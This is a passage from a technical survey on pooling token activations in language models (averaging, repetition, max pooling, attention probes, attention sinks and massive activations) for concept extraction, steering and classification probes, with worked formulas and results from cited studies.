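Averaging may raise a similarity score just by smoothing the vectors. To check this, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the averaged vectors 100 times and recomputed the alignment. The clean average scored higher than the noisy versions when captions were paired with the correct images, but not when the pairs were shuffled so that each caption had the wrong image.

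So smoothness alone does not raise the corrected CKA. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to complementary information at different tokens. Their main evidence comes from averaging the first, middle and final thirds of each reply separately, then mixing the three averages in 210 different proportions. The best mixtures always used all three thirds. The same was true when they divided the thirds into smaller pieces, and when they replaced captions with mathematics problems, science questions and descriptions of proteins.

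This result doesn't establish that the thirds contain different information. Suppose all three contain the same signal $s$, each with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. A mixture with weights $w_1,w_2,w_3$ that add up to 1 still has signal $s$, and its noise has variance

$$\sigma^2\,(w_1^2+w_2^2+w_3^2).$$

The noise variance is $\sigma^2$ if one third gets all the weight and $\sigma^2/3$ if the weights are equal. The best mixture would therefore use all three thirds even if they carried the same information. The shuffling control also cannot show whether the thirds carry different information, because cancelling noise around a real signal should help only when the pairs are correct.

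Wang and colleagues found an especially strong benefit when they mixed vectors from replies to three captions describing different parts of the same image. Averaging can therefore combine different content, but this experiment doesn't show whether the thirds of an ordinary reply differ in the same way. They also averaged over layers instead of tokens and saw no improvement over the best layer, so not all averaging helps. This second result is weaker evidence about noise, because successive layers add to the same running sum and so share most of their noise.

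Which explanation is right hardly matters to someone who only wants a good vector, but it matters more for concept directions. If the thirds differ only in noise, directions computed from each should agree once there are enough texts. If the thirds hold different content, the directions should still differ even then, and the average will blend them.

### Text that another model wrote

The steady improvement with more tokens depended on the source of the text. Wang and colleagues had OLMo3-7B-Think, a weaker open model, reply to the same prompts, then ran its replies through Qwen3-14B. As they included more tokens, the alignment of the average rose at first and then fell.

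Wang and colleagues suspect that the later tokens contradicted facts Qwen3 had learned. For example, OLMo3 wrote that the Poolbeg station was near Toronto. In OLMo3's own vectors, averaging improved the scores for its replies, but Qwen3's replies to the same prompts scored even higher. The accuracy of the text therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether the model processing it also wrote it. Accuracy may not be the only factor, though, because the average also did not rise steadily when gpt-oss-20b, which they consider a stronger model, processed Qwen3's text.

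Many datasets for concept extraction consist of passages written by people or by a model other than the one being studied. A result about averaging over a model's own replies may not transfer to these passages, and averaging over more of each passage could make the vector worse. Checking how the result changes with the number of tokens is better than assuming that the longest span is best.

### Reading the prompt twice

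The causal mask does more than remove information from early tokens. It also makes different texts look alike. If two texts of $T$ tokens have the same first $m$ tokens, their vectors at those positions are identical, and the averages differ by

$$\phi(x)-\phi(x')=\frac1T\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}(h_t-h'_t).$$

"The harpsichord that my uncle left me sounds awful" becomes praise if the last word is changed to "wonderful". The tokens before that word contribute the same vectors to both sentences' averages, so only the last word distinguishes the complaint from the praise.

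Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* by giving the model the text twice, in a prompt to rewrite or repeat it. They average only over the second copy, where even the first word can draw on the whole first copy.

To test whether early tokens pick up later content this way, they had GPT-4 write sets of three sentences with identical first halves: a reference, a sentence whose second half paraphrased the reference's, and a sentence whose second half meant something different. They then averaged over only the first half of each sentence's second copy. The paraphrase's vector was typically closer to the reference's than the other sentence's was. With a single copy, all three vectors would have been identical, so the information that distinguished them can only have come from the first copy.

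Repetition improved the average considerably on selected tasks from MTEB, a standard collection of tests for text embeddings. The table gives the mean score of Mistral-7B without any embedding training.

| Readout | Text once | Text twice |
|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 45.88 | 55.07 |
| Last token | 32.52 | 36.60 |

When the prompt asked for a one-word summary, the last token scored 54.96, almost as high as the average over the second copy of a repeated text. Springer and colleagues found that results with this prompt depended more on its exact wording. When they appended a random token to each sentence in their synthetic data, the last-token readout did poorly, while the average over the second copy still did well. With LLaMA-2-7B, repetition raised the overall score from 44.65 to 50.26 but lowered the scores for search and for classifying pairs of texts.

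Embedding training removes most of the difference between averaging and using the last token. After Springer and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with each method, averaging scored 62.96 with one copy of the input and 64.22 with two, while the last token scored 63.98 and 64.68. The last token, which was far behind without training, was now slightly ahead, as one would expect if training can teach almost any position to summarise the input.

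Repeating the text roughly doubles the length of the input. The model can also predict most tokens in the second copy by looking them up in the first, so the vectors from the second copy may partly reflect copying. If all texts use the same prompt, taking a mean difference should remove much of this effect. However, these scores come from search, clustering and similar tasks, so they don't show how well the method isolates a concept.

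### What an average throws away

Averaging discards information about how the token vectors spread around their mean, even when every token can attend to the whole text. A review that is furious in one half and delighted in the other could have the same average as one that is lukewarm throughout. This doesn't matter for detecting overall sentiment, but it would hide the concept "mixed feelings".

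Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how often two texts have similar averages but different spreads. For each pair they computed

$$(1-d_\mu)\,d_\Sigma,$$

where $d_\mu$ is the distance between the two averages and $d_\Sigma$ the distance between the two covariance matrices, which describe how the token vectors scatter. Both distances run from 0 to 1. The product is large only if the averages are close and the spreads are far apart, which is the case in which averaging loses a real difference.

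Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, the score averaged 0.396 for BERT and 0.018 for GTE, an embedding model trained from BERT. Most of the other embedding models also scored lower than the models they were trained from, although one scored higher (0.313, compared with 0.242). Among the 12 models tested, those with lower scores tended to do better on MTEB (rank correlation −0.678).

Hara and colleagues attribute the low scores to the token vectors of a text lying close to their average in the trained models, which leaves little spread for averaging to discard. They prove that averaging must lose little information when the scatter is small relative to the length of the average vector. They also give conditions under which a simplified attention layer concentrates the token vectors in this way. They tentatively suggest that training has this effect because the training loss depends only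 on the average, and the model can make the average reliable by moving all token vectors towards it.

However, every model they tested was an encoder, and decoders may not show the same concentration. Concentration also makes averaging harmless but not especially useful, since a single token close to the average would do nearly as well. Similarly, Wang and colleagues object that the account explains why averaging need not damage a representation, but not why the average over a reply keeps improving as more tokens are included.

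### A steering test with languages

Embedding scores don't show whether an average gives a good steering direction. Kirtane and Huang (2026) compared the two readouts for steering in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct six worked examples in English, followed by a math problem in another language, and tried to improve its answers by adding a "language vector" to the residual stream.

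To build the vector, they ran parallel English and foreign-language texts, each containing six questions and answers, through the model and took the mean difference in activations between the two languages. For each text, they averaged the activations over all tokens and, for comparison, also tried using only the last token. The table shows accuracy over 12 languages, with 84 test problems each.

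| Condition | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| No steering | 61.01 |
| Vector from the last token | 59.92 |
| Random vector of the same length as the language vector | 62.43 |
| Vector from the average | 65.87 |

The average was better than the last token in 11 languages and tied in Japanese, where no setting had beaten the unsteered model in validation. It gave five more correct answers out of 84 per language than the last-token vector, which did worse than no steering. A random vector gained 1.4 points, so the size of such gains may partly reflect tuning. Kirtane and Huang chose the layer, strength and steered positions separately for each language, and with that much choice, some setting can help even when the vector is meaningless.

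Kirtane and Huang suggest that a text's language shows throughout it, while the last token is sensitive to punctuation and other incidental details of how the text ends. The design of the texts may have mattered even more. Only the questions were in the foreign language. In both versions, the reasoning after each question was in English and the answer was the same number, so any difference at the last token had to come through attention to earlier questions. The average included the foreign words directly, though the English words diluted them. Last-token vectors from texts entirely in one language might have done better.

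The comparison also covers only one model and one set of problems. Vectors from the two readouts can differ in length, in which case the same steering strength produces interventions of different sizes. Still, the averaged readout worked better in this case for changing the model's behavior, on a property that is clearly spread over many tokens.

### Where the average should start and stop

The dilution formula is a reason to average only over tokens that can carry the concept. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) did this in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, in which a character feels the emotion. They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, because the emotion should be apparent by then.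 This also keeps the start token out of the average.

For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the mean over all emotions to remove what the stories have in common. They then removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral transcripts from the resulting vectors, using enough directions to explain half the variance in those transcripts. The final vectors responded most strongly to the parts of a story that express the emotion or let the reader infer it. The average therefore included many tokens with little signal but still produced a usable direction, as one would expect with 1,200 stories per emotion.

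Skipping the early tokens can also help with generated text. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) adds different vectors to a model to create different versions, and trains a classifier to recognise, token by token, which version wrote a text. The classifier's accuracy was near chance at the first tokens and later approached that of a majority vote over all tokens. Leaving out the early tokens would have improved the vote, but the method would then no longer have worked for texts of every length.

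In a conversation, the choice of span also determines whose emotion the vector represents. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues, choosing the user's and the assistant's emotions independently. They computed separate vectors for each speaker's emotion on each speaker's turns. The vector for the user's anger on the user's turns closely resembled the one for the assistant's anger on the assistant's turns. But on the same turns, the vectors for the current speaker's emotion were nearly orthogonal to those for the other speaker's emotion.

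Averaging over the whole dialogue would mix the two. Suppose a researcher wants a vector for the user's anger, and both speakers contribute equally many tokens. The user's turns supply the present-speaker direction $v_p$ and the assistant's turns the other-speaker direction $v_o$, so the result is

$$v=\tfrac12(v_p+v_o).$$

If the two vectors are orthogonal and equally long, $v$ has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each. $v$ would respond to an angry user during the user's turn, but also to an angry assistant during the assistant's turn, since both use $v_p$.

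A single template position captured the emotion of the coming reply nearly as well as an average over the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues measured the emotion vectors on eight prompts at the punctuation ending the user's message, at the colon after "Assistant", and averaged over the first 20 tokens of the reply. Measurements at the colon had a correlation of 0.87 with the reply average, compared with 0.59 for those at the user's punctuation. Using the colon also avoids generating the reply, which helps when there are many prompts.

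Averaging over more tokens doesn't help if the activations at those tokens don't carry the concept. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a vector that would reflect a speaker's emotion at every token, even while the speaker hides it or talks about something else. They trained a classifier on such dialogues, and it identified the emotion in 39% to 83% of held-out cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But it responded weakly to ordinary documents, and the passages it responded to most contained little discernible emotion. They suspect that the classifier had learned quirks of its training data. If the model stores such a state at all, the state may be held in the keys and values of earlier tokens and retrieved by attention when relevant. An average over a calm stretch of conversation would then contain little of a speaker's hidden anger, however many tokens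 it covered.

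## Scoring every token and learning which ones count

Methods that use the last token, a template position or the plain average fix the token weights in advance. This is a problem if the evidence for a concept sits in a few tokens whose position varies between texts. In a paragraph about spilled coffee, for example, the one sarcastic sentence may come first, last or in the middle. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the usual reason for reading the whole sequence, which is that each vector contains some of the earlier context in compressed and filtered form, so no single position keeps all of it.

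Max pooling helps detect hallucinations in long answers. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared detectors on answers of up to 1,024 tokens, with one label per answer. Max pooling of the token representations had the highest mean AUROC in all six conditions, and at 1,024 tokens it beat probes at fixed positions by 6.8 to 21.8 points. But mean pooling also beat the fixed positions in every condition, so part of the gain comes from using the whole answer.

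### Pooling first or scoring first

A linear probe with mean pooling gives the same score whether we average the token vectors and then score the result, or score every token and then average the scores. This follows from the earlier formula for weighted sums. With max pooling, the order generally matters, as two invented texts of two tokens each show.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept direction | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
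| Token vectors | (3, 3) and (1, 0) | (3, 0) and (0, 3) |
| Token scores | 0 and 1 | 3 and 3 |
| Average the vectors, then score | 0.5 | 3 |
| Score, then average | 0.5 | 3 |
| Largest value of each coordinate, then score | 0 | 6 |
| Score, then take the maximum | 1 | 3 |

Taking the largest coordinates first hides the higher-scoring token in text 1 and produces a score in text 2 that neither token reached.

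The equality for the mean also fails if the probe does anything nonlinear to each token before averaging, such as turning its score into a probability. It also holds only for a given direction. A probe trained on averages can learn a considerably different direction from one trained on single tokens, because each learns to separate the kind of input it was trained on.

Scoring each token before pooling is useful even when the final number is the same, because it provides a heat map of the scores across the text. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for its mean-pooled probes.

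### The maximum as a detector

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scores each text by its highest token score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the evaluation texts for each concept. Later work often uses this rule as a reference point. The paper compares detectors for 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 144 training texts per concept. Some negative test texts contain a word related to the concept but use it in another sense.

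The mean difference reached an average AUROC of 0.942 and a linear probe 0.940. These figures may not come from the maximum, because the paper's results section describes a passage's score as the mean of its token scores. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the list the concepts came from favours concepts tied to particular tokens. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so many of the texts must have contained giveaway words.

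Their linear probe was trained on token labels, but each token was given the label of its whole text. If a complaint shows at only five of a text's hundred tokens, the other 95 are still labeled as complaint. The probe evidently worked despite this. A direction fitted only at the last token is a riskier choice for scoring every token. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, such a direction did worse in all six comparisons when taking the maximum token score.

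### Only the highest scores stand out

In *SuperActivators*, Goldberg, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined how token scores are distributed in images and text. Their text datasets mark the exact span that expresses a concept. To get these spans, they had GPT-4o write paragraphs with one sarcastic sentence, or put neutral sentences around existing sarcastic tweets and emotional Reddit comments.

They then compared the scores of tokens inside the spans with those of tokens from texts without the concept. The two distributions overlapped heavily. Even at the best layers, most tokens inside the spans typically scored no higher than the top 1% of tokens from the other texts. A small group, which Goldberg and colleagues call SuperActivators, scored far higher, and a substantial proportion of the texts with the concept contained at least one.

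Their detector sets a threshold from this upper tail:

$$\tau_\delta=Q_{1-\delta}(S^+),$$

where $S^+$ contains the scores of all tokens inside the spans of the validation texts, and $Q_{1-\delta}$ is the value that a share $\delta$ of them exceed. With 2,000 such tokens and $\delta=10\%$, the threshold is the score that the top 200 exceed. A new text counts as positive if its highest-scoring token reaches the threshold. Goldberg and colleagues chose $\delta$ and the layer for each concept by the F1 score on validation texts.

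The table shows F1 scores on new texts for linear probes on a Llama-3.2 model with 11 billion parameters. The second-to-last row shows the result of averaging the token vectors and scoring the average with a direction trained on such averages. The row above it uses the direction trained on single tokens.

| Detector | Sarcastic paragraphs | Sarcastic tweets | 14 emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
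| Random token | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Last token | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Average, token direction | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Average, own direction | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| SuperActivators | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

For the paragraphs, averaging the token scores was no better than always answering "yes". Using only the highest scores worked much better. The tokens with those scores did not cluster at any one position, so a fixed rule for choosing positions should fail here. For emotions, the best $\delta$ was usually between 2% and 10%.

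The tweets are a weaker case. The best $\delta$ there was about 40%, and even a random token reached 0.89. GPT-4o had expanded the sarcastic tweets and the sincere versions with different prompts, so the two sets may differ in style throughout. Across three models and four ways of finding a direction, the average with its own direction beat SuperActivators on the tweets in 10 of 12 cases.

Averaging scored higher in all three columns when the direction was trained on averages, so part of its low score comes from using a direction made for tokens. The tables also omit the most informative comparison, an ordinary maximum with an ordinary threshold. For a given direction and layer, the SuperActivator detector ranks texts exactly as AxBench's maximum does, and only its method of choosing the threshold is new. The results therefore support using the highest scores, but they don't show that the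 special threshold improves detection.

Marking spans takes a lot of work, so Goldberg and colleagues also tried fixing $\delta$ at 10%. For text, this meant keeping the top 2% of tokens, roughly two per text, and learning the threshold from labels for whole texts. The scores hardly changed (0.87, 0.92 and 0.45).

### How an attention probe works

An attention probe trains a new query for the concept and applies it to every token. The learned weights can fall anywhere between those of a maximum and those of a mean. The rule for choosing one of four template tokens at each layer used the model's own attention instead of a trained query.

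EleutherAI, a research group, published a version with several heads. Each head has a query vector $q$, a value vector $v$ and a position bias $b$, and computes

$$a_t=\frac{\exp(q\cdot h_t+b\,t)}{\sum_{i=1}^{T}\exp(q\cdot h_i+b\,i)},\qquad \text{score}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t\,(v\cdot h_t).$$

The query assigns each token a number for how much it counts, the softmax turns these numbers into weights that add up to 1, and the value vector determines what each token contributes. The probe sums the scores of its heads.

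Suppose the position bias is zero and the text is "My harpsichord sounds awful." The query gives 4 for "awful", 2 for the full stop and 0 for each of the other five tokens, so the weights are 0.82 for "awful", 0.11 for the full stop and about 0.015 for each of the others. If the value scores are 3 for "awful", 1 for the full stop and −0.5 for each of the others, the head's score is 2.52. The plain average of the same value scores is 0.21.

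The simpler readouts are special cases of this head. With $q$ and $b$ at zero, all weights are equal and the head is a mean probe, which is how EleutherAI initializes it. A very large $b$ gives all the weight to the last token. If $q$ is a very large multiple of $v$, the head returns the maximum of the value scores.

Each head also provides a concept direction. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* trains a single-head probe three times and steers with the average of the three probes' classification vectors.

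### Where attention probes helped and where they didn't

EleutherAI tested these probes on two small Gemma models, using two collections of classification datasets. On the first, MOSAIC, mean probes generally beat last-token probes. Attention probes with eight heads mostly beat mean probes, but those with one head had mixed results.

In the second collection, Neurons In A Haystack, last-token probes generally beat mean probes. Attention probes with even one head also beat mean probes, but those with eight heads were not clearly better than last-token probes. Since the attention probe could have reproduced the last-token readout, the failure must come from its training rather than from what it can express. The optimizer also mattered, because eight-head probes always beat mean probes trained with the same optimizer but only usually beat those trained with a better one.

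Other comparisons range from a very large gain to a large loss. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer to exam questions from its reasoning. An attention probe was right 87.98% of the time and a linear probe 31.85%. To check that the attention probe was not working out the answer itself, the study trained another on random labels, which reached 28.24%. This check is weaker than it looks, because random labels contain no pattern that carries over to new questions, so even a powerful probe would score near chance on them.

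In *Pool Me Wisely* (2025), by contrast, attention pooling on Qwen2.5-14B classified 66.4% of banking queries correctly, compared with 85.4% for the plain average. On next-token prediction, attention pooling reached 40.6% and the last token 91.0%. These results are a reason to compare an attention probe with both the plain average and the last token on the same data, rather than assume it is better.

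### Choosing tokens and layers together

Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, extended the idea to layers. Their probe summarises the tokens within each layer as one vector, then combines the layer vectors into a single vector for a linear classifier. The model stays unchanged. They tried three ways of summarising, each applied to both tokens and layers: a fixed mean or maximum, a small gate that learns weights, and multi-head self-attention, which also mixes information between the vectors before pooling them.

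The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, measured by F1 on the two safety datasets and accuracy on Emotion. The last column shows how probes trained on WildGuardMix performed on ToxicChat.

| Summary | Trained parameters | ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | Emotion | New dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean or maximum | about 3,000 | 73.5 | 82.8 | 69.2 | 53.3 |
| Gate | about 100,000 | 80.5 | 86.0 | 84.6 | 64.8 |
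| Self-attention | about 35 million | 84.5 | 88.6 | 87.7 | 72.9 |

The fixed summary needs up to 18,000 parameters for Emotion, which has more classes. The order was the same on ToxicChat with two larger models. On two sets of film reviews, the three methods scored within about three points of one another.

The gate's gain can't come from picking out a single decisive token in a long prompt. Its weights are

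$$a_i=\frac{\exp(\tanh(w\cdot h_i))}{\sum_j\exp(\tanh(w\cdot h_j))},$$

and since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, no token can weigh more than $e^2\approx7.4$ times as much as another. In a prompt of 100 tokens, one token can get at most about 7% of the weight. The gate is a gently adjusted average, and apparently that is often enough.

It is also unclear how much of the gain, if any, comes from the choice of tokens, because each method also chooses how to use layers and the results don't separate the two. Meyoyan and Del Corro plot only layer weights, which show their method drawing on layers 17 to 28 for toxic prompts.

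These probes also produce a concept direction that mixes all layers and doesn't correspond to any single one, so there is no obvious layer at which to add it back when steering.

### Overfitting and scarce examples

A one-head attention probe has about twice as many parameters as a linear probe, and an eight-head probe has about sixteen times as many. Yet when Meyoyan and Del Corro tested their probes on a new dataset, the largest lost the least, 12 points compared with 20 for the fixed summary. This is some evidence that bigger probes don't merely memorise. However, their smallest dataset had 7,000 examples and they tried about 100 configurations on each dataset, so the result may not hold for a researcher with only AxBench's 144 texts per concept.

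*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found attention pooling consistently worse than mean pooling when positive texts were rare and the probe used features designed to transfer between models. The paper suggests that an attention probe must learn which tokens to weight as well as what to detect, and a few positive texts provide little training signal for finding the right tokens. Balancing the classes helped substantially. The two methods performed similarly on ordinary features from a single model.

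Giving the rare positives more weight in the loss balances the classes without discarding negatives. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) did this for their linear probes in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, where they trained probes to detect spam with 1 to 10 positive emails. Keeping all 1,750 negatives, instead of only as many as there were positives, raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on average.

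### Long texts and outliers

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) show in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the pooling rule can depend strongly on text length. They trained probes, mostly on short prompts, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and tested them on prompts padded with code, typically to around 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
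|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Maximum | 0.3% | 7.76% | 0.4% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 1.88% | 43.97% | 0.0% |
| Highest window of 10 tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% |

Mean pooling missed nearly every long attack because averaging diluted the signal from the relevant tokens. Attention pooling had the same problem because softmax gives each irrelevant token a small weight, and these weights add up over hundreds of thousands of tokens.

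The maximum has the opposite problem, since a longer text offers more chances for a harmless token to score high. If each token independently has a chance $p$ of crossing the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is

$$1-(1-p)^T.$$

With $p$ at one in a million, the chance of at least one false alarm is 0.1% for a text of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000. Extra heads add more chances for a false alarm, and a version of the maximum with 20 heads flagged 82.14% of the long harmless prompts.

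Two remedies worked. The first takes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so a single stray token is no longer enough to produce a high score. The second trains the attention probe on long prompts as well, which made training 22 times as expensive. Neither should be necessary for extracting concepts from texts of similar length, since Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes do very well when training and test texts resemble each other.

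Outliers can make the maximum score useless even in short texts. If the start token scores 50 in every text and all other tokens score between −5 and 5, every text gets a maximum of 50 and the AUROC is 0.5.

### Looking at the weights

Learned weights can also reflect accidental patterns in the dataset, such as complaints ending in a full stop more often than the neutral texts. In an average over 100 tokens, the last token has a weight of 1/100, but an attention probe can give it nearly all the weight.

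But researchers can look for this kind of error by checking which tokens received the weight. In a set of short biographies, EleutherAI found that the probe attended to gender-related words. This is reassuring if the probe is meant to detect gender, but a probe for occupation that attends to the same words may be using gender as a proxy. A mean probe might also rely on those words, but its weights would not show it. The weights are easiest to inspect when there are few heads, since EleutherAI also found that attention generally spreads more widely as heads are added.

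Goldberg and colleagues tested whether the highest-scoring tokens help locate a concept. They used LIME, a method that removes parts of a text and measures how a chosen score changes. The words LIME highlighted matched the marked spans in the tweets with an F1 of 0.76 when the score measured similarity to the general sarcasm direction, and 0.89 when it measured similarity to the average of the text's own SuperActivators.

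The highest-scoring token may well be the full stop after the word that expresses the concept, rather than the word itself. To check that a complaint detector doesn't merely recognise full stops, one can change "awful" to "wonderful" in "My harpsichord sounds awful." and see whether the score at the full stop falls.

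## How start tokens, delimiters and end markers distort an average

Mean pooling gives every token the same weight, but in the middle layers of many language models, a few tokens have vectors more than a hundred times as long as the rest. In a short text, one such token can contribute more to the average than all the words combined. It is usually the first token, which is often a start token that contains no information about the text.

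### Attention sinks and massive activations

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so even when the head has nothing useful to collect at some position, it must put the weight somewhere. Most models learn to put it on the first token. A token that receives much attention but contributes little content is called an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found that in a typical prompt almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B went to the start token (*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, 2025). They argue that sinks are useful because they keep tokens from mixing too much. In Gemma 7B, replacing one word ("greatest" with "best") changed the other tokens' vectors much more when the prompt had no start token.

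Attention to a sink adds little to other tokens because the sink's value vectors are short. But Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the sink's vector in the residual stream is very long. The length comes from a few coordinates with values thousands of times the typical size, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest averaged 2,557 and −1,507 over 100 texts, while the median magnitude was about 0.2. Massive activations always occurred in the same two of the model's 4,096 coordinates, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or newline.

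Normalisation connects the two phenomena. Before each attention step and each feed-forward step, the model rescales every token's vector to a standard length. Leaving out some learned factors, the rule is

$$\mathrm{Norm}(h)=\sqrt d\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

At a token with massive activations, a few very large coordinates make up nearly all of the vector after normalisation, and the rest shrink to almost nothing. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains that the token therefore gives later layers nearly the same input whatever the text, and attention heads can learn to target it. Normalisation also shrinks the massive values before each layer uses them, but a researcher who averages vectors straight from the residual stream skips that step and gets them at full size.

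Because of the causal mask, a start token's vector is the same in every text, apart from rounding. Massive activations at other tokens are nearly constant too. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B with their averages over 100 texts, the model's mean accuracy on five tests went from 68.95% to 68.94%. Setting the values to zero instead reduced accuracy to 36.75%. The model needs these values, but they contain very little information about the particular text.

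The distortion is confined to certain layers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that one or two early layers add massive activations to the residual stream, and that a few late layers cancel them by adding nearly opposite values.

| Model | Layers | Massive activations appear in layer | Later layers cancel them in layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 4 | 39 and 40 |
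| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4 and 5 | 27 and 28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 7 | 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

Researchers usually extract concepts from the layers in between. In Qwen3-8B, the problem would affect an average at layer 18 but not one at layer 5. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Gemma-2-2B and several Gemma-3 models, the values instead keep growing with depth.

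### What one huge vector does to an average

Suppose a text has $T$ tokens, the first of which is a start token with vector $s$, and let $c$ be the average vector of the other $T-1$. The average over all tokens is then

$$\phi(x)=\frac{1}{T}\,s+\frac{T-1}{T}\,c .$$

With the two LLaMA2-7B values above as its only large coordinates, $s$ has a length of $\sqrt{2557^2+1507^2}\approx 2{,}968$. If $c$ has a length of 20, the start token contributes 148 to the average of a 20-token text and the content contributes 19. A length of 20 is roughly that of one ordinary token's vector in that model, since 4,096 normally distributed coordinates with a median magnitude of 0.2 give a length of about 19. Averaging different tokens makes $c$ shorter, so this assumption probably understates the problem.

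Now take two texts of the same length whose contents have nothing in common, so that their content vectors are orthogonal to each other and to $s$. Their averages should have a cosine similarity of 0. Instead it is

$$\cos=\frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{\lVert s\rVert^2+(T-1)^2\lVert c\rVert^2}.$$

| Tokens per text | Cosine similarity of the two averages |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 0.50 |
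| 400 | 0.12 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 |

When the average includes the start token, a 20-token complaint about a harpsichord and a 20-token recipe for soup have almost identical mean representations. Most of this distortion is gone at 400 tokens, because the start token's share of the average falls as the text gets longer.

A mean difference removes the start token entirely if all texts have the same length. If they don't, the difference between two averages is

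$$\phi(x)-\phi(x')=\Bigl(\frac1T-\frac1{T'}\Bigr)s+\frac{T-1}{T}\,c-\frac{T'-1}{T'}\,c'.$$

If the complaints in a dataset have 20 tokens and the neutral texts have 25, the start token's term has a norm of about 30, while each text's content contributes about 19. The "complaint" direction will therefore mostly be the direction of the start token.

Matching the average length of the two sets is not enough, because the formula depends on $1/T$ rather than $T$. Suppose all positive texts have 20 tokens, while half of the negative texts have 10 and half have 30. Both sets average 20 tokens, but $1/T$ averages 0.050 for the positive texts and 0.067 for the negative texts, so the leftover term has a length of about 49. Matching texts one to one by length avoids this.

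### Which analyses suffer most

The table shows that cosine similarity is badly distorted. So is any similarity matrix built from it, including the nearest-neighbour comparisons that researchers use to check whether related texts lie close together. If all texts have the same length, $s/T$ is the same in each, so subtracting the average over all texts before computing the similarities removes the distortion. If the lengths differ, subtraction leaves a part that depends on length.

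The same holds for principal components of averaged vectors. Centring removes a constant, but if text length $T$ varies, the first component may mostly sort the texts by $1/T$. Centered kernel alignment also removes only a constant.

Principal components of the separate token vectors are worse off. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one very long row dominates the whole matrix of token vectors. Let $M$ be the squared length of the start token's vector, $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and $\alpha$ a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the others align with it. The largest singular value $\sigma_1$, which measures how much of the matrix lies along its strongest direction, then satisfies

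$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+\alpha R .$$

The total over all directions is $M+R$, so the strongest direction has a share of at least $(M+\alpha R)/(M+R)$. With the figures above and $\alpha=0$, this lower bound is more than 99.9% for a text of 20 tokens and 98% for one of 400. The start token dominates the matrix up to much longer texts than it does the average, because the matrix sums squared lengths. The start token and the content contribute equally to the average at about 150 tokens, but to the matrix only at about 22,000.

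Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the theorem by preventing the long vector from forming. In LLaMA3-8B, they removed what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the start token. The start token's vector was then at most twice as long as the others, instead of the usual hundred times or more. The entropy of the matrix, which is low when a few directions dominate, stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The experiment is close to a before-and-after test of the distortion, but it changes the model's computation and doesn't measure how well an average detects a concept. The result also suggests caution about reports that middle layers "compress" their representations, since the low entropy may come almost entirely from one token.

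A linear probe is less vulnerable because it can learn to ignore the affected coordinates, but it can also learn to use them. In this example, the coordinate with the value 2,557 at the start token averages about 128 in a text of 20 tokens and 102 in one of 25, so a probe can infer the text's length from it. If length predicts the label, the AUROC will be misleadingly high.

Steering with a contaminated direction may also make the model write worse text for reasons unrelated to the concept. Suppose we add the leftover term from the 20-and-25 example to an ordinary token vector of length 20. If the two are orthogonal, the new vector has a length of about 36, so the next normalisation shrinks the token's original content by about 44%.

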